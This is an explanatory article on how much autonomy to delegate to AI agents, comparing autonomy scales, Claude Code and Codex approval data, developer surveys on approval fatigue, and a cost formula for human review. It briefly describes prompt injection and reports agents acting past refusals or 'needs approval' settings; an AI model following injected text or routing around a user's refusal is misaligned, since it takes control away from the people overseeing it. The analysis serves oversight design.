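# Staged delegation of autonomy to AI agents: how much to hand over and when

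## What is staged delegation to an AI agent?

Staged delegation means letting an AI system act on someone's behalf under close supervision at first, then giving it more freedom as people gain reason to rely on it, and less if it does badly. This has become necessary because AI systems, besides answering questions, now run commands on computers, send messages and move money, and somebody has to decide which of these actions they may take without asking.

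An online shop might use an AI system to handle customer complaints. For the first month, the system reads each complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, which an employee checks and sends. Then the shop lets the system issue refunds of up to $50 without review, while larger ones still go to an employee. Some months later, the system takes on disputes, where the customer and the courier disagree about a parcel and someone has to decide who gets the money. If the shop then finds that it paid several customers twice, it can limit the system to small refunds again until it knows why.

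The system in this invented case is an agent, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as paying a single refund or emailing the courier. The agent's authority is what the shop permits it to do without asking. A stage is a period during which the agent has a fixed set of permissions for a given kind of task. Promotion moves the agent to a stage with more authority, and demotion moves it back to one with less. An approval prompt is a request for an employee to accept or reject one action before it runs. Under an auto-approve setting, actions run without this request. The shop is the adopter, and the developer is whoever built the underlying model.

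Not everyone uses the word "agent" this way. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition in the research literature. The large developers also differ. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. This ambiguity has practical effects. In a user study Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. Tool use is the part of the definition that matters for delegation, because without tools an agent has no actions to permit or forbid.

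### Capability and authority

Capability is what an agent is able to do, and authority is what it is allowed to do. People usually distinguish the two when dealing with each other, but often confuse them when dealing with machines. A newly hired accountant may know how to wire a million dollars and still need a second signature to do it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this distinction to AI agents there.

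An agent's authority can fall short of its capability or exceed it. The shop's agent may be able to settle disputes well on its first day, but the shop may still restrict it to drafts because nobody there has seen it work. Too much authority is more dangerous. If a crude system that matches keywords in complaints to refund amounts has unlimited access to the payment account, any customer who uses the right words gets a refund.

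Zheng and colleagues therefore rate each system twice. The capability rating runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. A C3 agent can carry out a task that a person has defined ("analyze this dataset"), while a C4 agent can start from a goal, such as a finished market report, and work out the tasks itself. The second rating, the "allowed autonomy level", covers only what the system is permitted to do.

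| Allowed autonomy level | What the person does | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work, calling on the agent for single pieces of it | One bounded task per call | A wrong result that the person can correct on the spot |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions, makes the decisions, carries them out | Analyse and recommend | Bad advice, and perhaps a worse human decision |
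| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Multi-step work, provided each action has approval, is reversible or comes with some other safeguard | An unwanted action, usually with limited harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance, handles exceptions | Open-ended work with no approval of single actions, some of them irreversible | A mistake in the goal or the limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Run operations within that policy | A breakdown of governance |

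On this scale the shop's agent starts at A2, since a draft is only a recommendation. Small refunds fit A3 because the $50 limit acts as a safeguard, not because they are reversible. Money that has reached a customer's bank account is hard to get back, so the payment is close to an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo without great effort or expense. Disputes belong at A4 if the agent decides them without an employee looking at each one. Zheng and colleagues stress that reversibility depends on the application. They count a coding agent's change to a source-code repository as reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process.

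In their procedure, a system's capability limits its autonomy, so a C3 system can have A3 autonomy at most. Within that limit, the organisation asks whether the risk at a given level is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone deploys it.

ExxonMobil runs two systems with less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervising agent passes requests to other agents that detect the gap, read the logs and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4, although each component is only C3, because the combination can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps". They limit it to A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a badly run repair job can corrupt the data systems downstream. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 unstructured field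 reports a year. It is capable of C3 work but may only advise (A2), because its conclusions can't be checked against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment cannot be replaced once it is in the well.

The more capable system got more authority, but the stated reasons are that its outputs can be checked and its repairs can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues also say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, which seems too strong. They give no error or incident figures for either system, and they don't compare either one with the same system at another level. The cases therefore show that a large company can use the distinction, but not that it picked the right levels.

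### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a better-known scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and it sorts agents by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, the essay compares five levels of autonomy using the same model, tools, computer and request. In each case, the user asks the agent to explain what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

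At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she asks and completes lines of code as she types. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level, though their product examples date from June 2025 and several of the products have changed since.

At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. The agent reads and summarises the reports, while she handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her and she decides whether to pursue access. She can take over any of its work at any time, for instance when it starts inventing references. Their example was OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

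At level 3, she is a consultant and can no longer take over. The agent plans and executes most of the work and asks for her expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature to pursue. She can pause it, comment and request changes, but she does not edit the product herself. Gemini Deep Research is an example of this level.

At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. A level 3 agent might ask what format she would like for a report, whereas a level 4 agent would choose a bullet-pointed document and ask her to approve it. Feng and colleagues give Devin, a coding agent, as one example of level 4. They worry that an approver who has little else to do will stop reading what she approves. In that case, the measure that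 matters is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer stops.

At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The agent plans, searches, analyses, rewrites and delivers the finished report. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They allow exceptions for closed test environments, and for material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

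"User" in this scheme can also mean another AI agent. A level 4 rating is therefore no guarantee that a human being approves anything.

The level numbers on the two scales are not equivalent. Feng and colleagues' level 2 agent already carries out tasks, whereas an agent at A2 may only recommend. At their level 4, a person still approves consequential actions, whereas at A4 nobody approves individual actions. A vendor's claim that a product is "level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the vendor is using.

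Zheng and colleagues hold that low capability limits autonomy, so they keep a simple pattern-recognition model at A1. Feng and colleagues disagree. They would call an agent highly autonomous if it ran unsupervised in the background all day, even if its only tool were a calculator. Feng and colleagues seem to be right, at least for narrow tasks. A spam filter cannot plan, yet people let it act thousands of times without asking, because it can do only one thing and the messages remain in a folder. A cap makes more sense when the task is broad enough for a weak agent to get into situations it cannot handle.

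But a scale of user roles can miss increases in the agent's authority. In the shop, an employee is an approver when the agent pays small refunds alone and passes larger ones to her. She is still an approver when it settles disputes and passes on only the hard ones, so the agent's level stays the same even though it has gained a good deal of authority. Feng and colleagues partly account for this by treating the range of an agent's tools as a separate property, which they call agency. To describe a stage fully, an adopter has to write down both the person's role and the agent's permitted actions, with their limits.

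### Where the scales come from

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea vehicles with varying degrees of automation. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that works by itself for short stretches. The ten levels of automation associated with their report became the standard reference. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) has a version that runs, in paraphrase, as follows:

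1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
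10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Adopters of AI agents now choose between several of these levels as settings. Level 5 is the approval prompt, and level 7 is auto-approve with a report afterwards. Neither of the newer scales has a separate step for level 6, the timed veto, though it suits the shop rather well. Each refund could wait ten minutes, during which an employee could cancel it.

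The council's panel, which was advising on air traffic control, found a single scale too coarse. It kept the ten levels for choosing decisions and actions, and added a separate scale for gathering information, which included filtering what a controller sees and attaching confidence estimates to it. The panel also tied the permissible level of automation to risk, and wanted tasks with uncertain consequences kept at lower levels. An automated instruction to a pilot is one such task, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong, whereas handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences.

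*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) takes the separation further by distinguishing four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In its first month, for example, the shop's agent gathers the order history with no human involvement and does nearly all of the analysis, but it only suggests a decision, and an employee sends the money. Calling the agent "low autonomy" would be accurate only for the last two functions.

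This also matters for safety. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. The employee who used to read complaints now reads the agent's summaries of them. She still makes every decision, but she relies on facts the agent selected. If the agent leaves out the courier's photograph of the parcel on the doorstep, she will approve a refund she would once have refused.

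The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticized the ladder itself in a 2020 paper. He argued that one-dimensional levels cover only situations in which more automation means less human control, and that even the four-function version treats full automation as the goal. He also quotes Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman's objection applies to AI agents. A shop can let its agent issue more refunds and also give employees a spending cap, a searchable log and a button that freezes all payments. The agent then does more by itself while employees gain control over the total amount refunded.

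### What a scale leaves open

Suppose the shop's employee has checked 400 drafts and changed none. Her manager can look up where the agent stands (A2) and what the next step would be (A3). Neither description covers whether 400 unchanged drafts are enough to take that step, or whether the limit should then be $50 or $500.

Feng and colleagues call their sketches of the levels descriptive rather than prescriptive. Zheng and colleagues object that the five user roles come with no procedure for judging an agent's capability or the consequences of its mistakes. They offer a partial procedure of their own. Its decisive step is judging whether the risk is acceptable, and for that they use ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires and advise other organisations to use whatever risk process they have. An organisation may advance from A2 to A3 as its confidence grows and its means of undoing mistakes mature,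 or go back if conditions change, but Zheng and colleagues leave it to the organisation to decide how much confidence is enough and how to measure it. The National Research Council likewise recommended gradual introduction with careful monitoring and set no thresholds.

The closest thing to a test is the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This is a sensible way to measure how much help an agent needs to finish its work, but a poor guide to how much authority to give it, because an agent can finish nearly every task alone and still, one time in a thousand, send a large payment to the wrong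 person. The proposal also leaves the evaluator to choose the success rate that counts as passing.

They make a related proposal that bears more directly on promotion. An outside body would issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and each certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and working environment. A developer who added a tool that can alter a database would have to apply again. For the shop, the 400 clean drafts would count for the agent that wrote them, but a new model or access to the supplier accounts would put that evidence in doubt. A promotion rule would have to state how long a record the agent needs and how much of that record still counts after such a change.

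## How much do people already let agents do on their own?

Many people have already decided how much autonomy to give their agents, either by changing a setting or by keeping the default. Some of the most detailed figures on these choices come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study used data from two products built on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The public API lets other companies build their own agents on Claude.

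In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in. On the API, they could see only single actions and could not tell which ones belonged to the same job, so they took a random sample of 998,481 actions. Privacy restrictions kept them from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them instead. For each API action, it estimated the risk, how independently the agent was working, whether a person seemed to be involved and whether the action was reversible.

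### Supervision in Claude Code

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between a person's request and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action before it runs to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

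That is probably part of the explanation, but the 40% figure describes an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day or more. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before that, so some of the apparent growth in trust could reflect who stayed.

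The interruptions are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, because people were mostly steering the work, and someone who steers closely can still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons.

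Claude Code also limits its own autonomy to some extent. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

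On the API, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. But customers may also have people review the results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

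Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the percentage doesn't show how many jobs include one. If an agent made 99 edits to a document and then emailed it to a client in every job, only 1% of its actions would be irreversible, but every job would include one. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by action gives extra weight to long jobs with many repeated steps, which are typical of programming. It also cannot distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

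### Is there a deployment overhang?

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed between October 2025 and January 2026, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic argues that better models were not the only cause, because the increase was smooth rather than jumping with each release. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

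Turn length is a poor measure of how much people let agents do on their own. Turns get longer when people assign harder tasks and shorter when the model gets faster. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so changes in who uses the product can affect turn length too. Most importantly, turn length doesn't measure how much authority an agent has. An agent may spend 45 minutes reading files it has no permission to change, or delete a database in three seconds.

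Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns lasted about 42 minutes, but Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's number measures human working time in a test without real consequences, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent finished a five-hour human job in 42 minutes, both numbers would be correct and there would be no gap.

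The better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, because it includes whether tasks succeeded. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less evidently did not ruin the work. However, these users work for the company that builds the agent, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. It may also be that people supervised the agent less because it had improved, which would mean autonomy was keeping pace with capability.

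I would guess that some overhang exists, but nobody has measured its size.

Even a large overhang would not mean that people should close it. ExxonMobil chose to give its drilling-data system less authority than the system's capability would allow. Whether to narrow an overhang depends on how much harm the extra failures would do, and neither turn length nor METR's estimate measures that harm.

The idea also suits companies that sell agents. The Decoder, a news site, noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI have promoted a similar account of models that can do more than people ask of them. In its study, Anthropic does not go so far as to tell users to grant agents more autonomy, but it opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and argues that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene.

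### Defaults and settings

When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so some of the caution in the data may reflect that default rather than users' decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

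Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in to auto mode, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October it said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

People who had pinned a default kept it, so the change mainly affected those who had never chosen one. In effect, Anthropic decided for them that their agents could act without asking, and nobody had checked how those agents had performed for them. Anthropic justified the change with general evidence, including an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on.

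Approval prompts had largely disappeared for many users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, a standing permission for shell commands that match a pattern. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. If these are shares of all active users, as seems likely, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very permissive one. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

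Auto mode therefore gives an agent more authority if its user used to read every prompt, but less if the user switched from bypass mode, because the classifier now checks every action and auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules. The figures come from a post that argues for auto mode, and Anthropic does not say how many of the bypassed sessions ran in sealed test environments, where skipping the checks may be reasonable.

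OpenAI built a similar reviewer but left it off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, can by default edit files and run commands inside the current project folder, but must ask before it changes files elsewhere or uses the network. In April 2026 the company introduced Auto-review, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a separate agent that approves or denies those requests in the user's place. Requests still go to the user unless OpenAI's customer selects the reviewer. Two programmers who never open the settings could therefore give similar agents quite different authority because they bought from different companies.

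Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, offers three permission levels for agents. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* names "Default approvals" as the starting point, which shows confirmation dialogs where the settings require them. "Bypass approvals" removes the dialogs, but the agent still waits if it needs a decision. "Autopilot" lets it continue until the task is complete. A reviewer for Visual Studio Magazine (2026) found the default tiresome, with nine stops in one test and thirteen in another. Techzine reported that version 1.124 enabled Autopilot by default for everyone, but this may mean only that the option became available, since users still set their own default level. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets a company's administrators prevent staff from skipping the prompts.

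The name of a setting doesn't always match what the agent is allowed to do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five Anthropic and OpenAI agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and they found no way to prevent this except by revoking access to the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission policy. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Adopters have to test an agent as well as read its settings to know what it is allowed to do.

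### What developers accept and what they check

Settings show whether a prompt appears but not whether anyone reads it, so researchers have had to ask users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work.

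Autonomy ratings varied more between developers than between activities. Testing received high autonomy from 53% of respondents and planning from 34%, but differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer treats particular activities, so developers may still take the task into account. But some are generally permissive and others generally strict. Wu and colleagues suggest that product design may contribute to this, because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. In VS Code, for example, users choose a permission level for each session (GitHub, 2026).

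*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier group of 448 Microsoft developers, who were asked where they did and did not want AI in their work. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. In the median answer, AI could produce the work but needed the developer's approval before it took effect. In 10% of answers, developers kept only an optional veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. The median developer wanted only advice from AI on design and planning, and on work such as mentoring and communication.

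Task type, attitudes and experience together accounted for about 7% of the variation in that study. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raised this to 49%. If team members each set permissions alone, one person's agent may have access to a production database that another's doesn't, largely because the two people differ.

The Microsoft answers probably date from July 2025, earlier than their publication date suggests. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a survey of 860 developers at the company that month, and Choudhuri and colleagues' figures for their own survey also add up to 860 before they removed people whose written answers were too thin to classify. Choudhuri and colleagues asked what developers wanted over the next one to three years, so the results describe what developers thought they would accept rather than what they did.

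Most of those developers wanted to sign off on the agent's work, but sign-off can happen without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without reviewing it closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Code review cannot substitute for checking the actions themselves, because an agent may upload a password file or delete a backup without leaving any trace in the finished code.

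"At least one of seven" is a low threshold, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is sensible. For single types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. More worryingly, people who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these findings rely on people's reports of their own habits.

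Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied individual permission decisions in *Let the Agent Do It?* by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Sixty-two percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights over the computer.

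Such limits hold only if people notice when a request crosses them. Someone who would refuse on principle to share customer records can still approve it by clicking through one of many prompts without reading it. Among respondents, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing and just tested the result and shipped it.

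Even an attentive person may grant an agent more than they intended. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, which the permission allowed. A third refused several requests from Codex, which then continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The same caution applies to the online shop's 400 unchanged refund drafts. If the employee stopped reading after the first fifty, the other 350 provide evidence about her attention but almost none about the agent.

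When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to see what the agent does, limits on what it can reach, or a way to undo its mistakes. Adopters can provide much of this second group without waiting for a better model, but only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

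### Evidence from outside software

Almost all of these figures concern programming. Software made up nearly half of the API actions in Anthropic's study, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Programming is an easy field in which to let an agent work alone, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic accepts that trust may grow more slowly there or take a different form.

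The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is particularly unlikely to carry over to other kinds of work. A coding agent mostly edits files, which it can change back. An agent that handles customer complaints mainly sends messages and pays refunds, which are harder to undo. The Microsoft survey gives some idea of what people might accept in such work, since even software developers wanted only advice from AI when the task involved mentoring or sensitive communication.

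A little evidence comes from everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people which actions a personal assistant should take automatically, which it should ask about first and which it should never take. The examples included paying a necessary fee of under $40, posting a public update nobody had requested and permanently deleting an old record. Salerno and colleagues report that when participants could set standing rules, they chose to be asked in most cases. That is a cautious starting point, but Claude Code's users also started with prompts, and many later switched them off.

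Programmers' habits probably carry over to other workers better than the percentages do. Salerno and colleagues cite research on Android permissions and browser warnings in which people paid limited attention to the requests, or less after seeing them repeatedly. An accounts clerk who approves payments all day, for example, has the same reasons as a programmer to stop reading them.

Defaults that let agents act on their own are spreading beyond software development faster than the published evidence. Anthropic says it used its tests of auto mode to strengthen the feature across its products, but the data it released with the announcement cover only Claude Code. They include no detection rate for a payment to the wrong supplier or a confidential email to the wrong client.

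## Which tasks and actions can be handed over?

Suppose the online shop's agent can look up an order, refund $80 or change a supplier's bank details, each within a few seconds. A mistaken lookup costs almost nothing, a mistaken refund costs $80, and a mistaken change of bank details could send a $40,000 payment to a thief. An adopter who considers only the agent's capability will miss this difference.

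*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect who should do it and under what supervision. They are complexity, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources required, constraints, verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility, contextuality (how much background and private information the task needs) and subjectivity. The paper, by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a conceptual framework and reports no experiments.

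Criticality, reversibility and verifiability matter most in deciding what to hand over. Under the framework, an agent can have standing permission for routine, low-criticality tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only for the duration of a single task, sometimes after a person approves. Verifiability determines whether to delegate a task in its present form. Cost, duration and resources mostly affect whether delegation is worthwhile.

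### Six criteria

An adopter should first consider how much could be lost, both in the usual case and in the worst plausible one. Permissions can limit the loss. An agent that can only read the customer database may leak its contents but cannot corrupt them, and an agent with a $50 refund limit cannot lose more than $50 on one refund.

Reversibility determines how much of a loss the adopter can recover. Tomašev and colleagues treat drafting an email as reversible, and sending one as irreversible, along with financial trades and database deletions. They would let the system automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but would stop the work or bring in a person if the failed task is both irreversible and critical.

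An action is not reversible once its consequences have spread, even if the system has an undo button. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives the example of a change that leads to a contract or a sale. Suppose a shop's agent lists a $500 camera at $5. An employee can correct the price in seconds, but forty customers may already have bought one. Adopters can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, suggest letting an agent hold an air fare without buying the ticket.

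How much a review can achieve depends on how easily the work can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, they would split it until each piece can be verified, which they call "contract-first decomposition". In a dispute over a missing parcel, the agent could check whether the delivery address matches the order and whether the courier's photograph shows the right door. But if the customer and the courier tell different stories, someone has to decide whom to believe, and splitting the task doesn't remove that judgement. The shop can hand over the checks and leave the decision to an employee.

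If the goal is unclear, even a capable agent may do the wrong task. Armesto and Kolb give the example of "notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. Other tasks, such as designing a logo, are unclear because success is a matter of taste, and for these Tomašev and colleagues recommend human feedback along the way. Such tasks can still be good ones to delegate, because a bad logo does little harm before it is printed.

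Exposure to untrusted content is more dangerous than ordinary sources of error because someone may be trying to cause the mistake. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the agent to follow instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a web page or an email. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. The shop's agent faces this risk constantly because customers can write anything in a complaint. Its error rate on honest complaints is a poor guide to how it will handle fraud, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it again.

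IMDA suggests mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. In the shop, the map might show that text from a complaint can influence the tool that changes bank details. The shop could then give that tool to a separate agent that never receives text from customers.

The last criterion is who bears the loss. If the agent wrongly blames the courier for a missing parcel, the courier pays, so the shop has less reason to prevent the mistake. Responsibility is even harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding "liability firebreaks" to these chains, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company would have to accept that liability.

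### When is a review worth its cost?

Several of these criteria can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p* and then causes a loss *L*. Without review, the average loss is *pL*. A review costs *c* and stops a share *d* of harmful actions, called the detection rate. The average cost with review is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, the cost of the review plus the average loss from harmful actions it misses.

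Review is the cheaper option when *pL* is greater than *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves the review rule:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

In other words, an adopter should review an action when the loss that the review prevents, on average, exceeds its cost.

A reviewed action is worth handing over when the adopter's benefit, compared with having a person do the work, exceeds *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. If the action is unreviewed, the benefit has to exceed *pL*.

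The table applies the rule to two of the shop's actions, using invented figures.

| | $80 refund | Change of supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss, *L* | $80 | $40,000 |
| Error probability, *p* | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of review, *c* | $1.50 | $10 |
| Average loss without review, *pL* | $0.40 | $200 |
| Loss that review prevents, *pdL* | $0.32 | $160 |
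| Loss that gets past review, *p*(1 − *d*)*L* | $0.08 | $40 |
| Total cost with review | $1.58 | $50 |

Reviewing the refund would cost $1.50 and prevent 32 cents of loss, so the shop should let the refund go through without review. Without review, delegation is worthwhile if it saves more than 40 cents per refund. At the same error and detection rates, a $1.50 review is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $375.

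Reviewing a change of bank details costs $10 and prevents $160 of loss, so the review is worthwhile. But delegating the change is worthwhile only if it saves more than $50 each time. An employee could probably make the change in ten minutes, so the labour saved is unlikely to be worth that much. If an employee working alone would fall for a fraudulent request once in a thousand changes, however, delegation would avoid an average loss of $40 per change and would have to save only another $10 in labour.

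If the employee reviews carelessly and stops only 20% of the bad changes, the review still prevents $40 of loss for $10, so the shop should keep it. But delegation now has to save more than $170 to be worthwhile, rather than $50. Poor review is therefore a reason to delegate less, and the shop would need to measure the employee's detection rate to know how much less.

The error probability *p* also varies within one type of action. For an $80 refund, review becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 2.3%. The shop could let most refunds through and have an employee check only those with warning signs, such as a customer's third claim in a month. IMDA similarly recommends human approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Estimating *p* requires a track record, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of that record.

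### Where expected value fails

An average doesn't account for the added harm of a loss that bankrupts the shop. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing the shop $2 million and bankrupting it. The average loss is $20 per action, and a review that stops 80% of the bad cases prevents $16 of it. If the review costs $18, the shop would skip it under the rule. Yet over 10,000 such actions, the chance of bankruptcy is almost 10% without review and about 2% with it. The owner may reasonably pay the extra $20,000 for that reduction, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A limit that prevents the agent from spending $2 million would be better still.

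Losses to third parties are easy to leave out of *L*. If the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, she may be killed, but the shop's own loss may be only the $30 a year that her business is worth. Even if *L* included her loss in full, the calculation would let the shop's savings offset harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. Some actions therefore need protections that no saving can override. Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors" for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data, which are checks that nobody could skip to save time or money.

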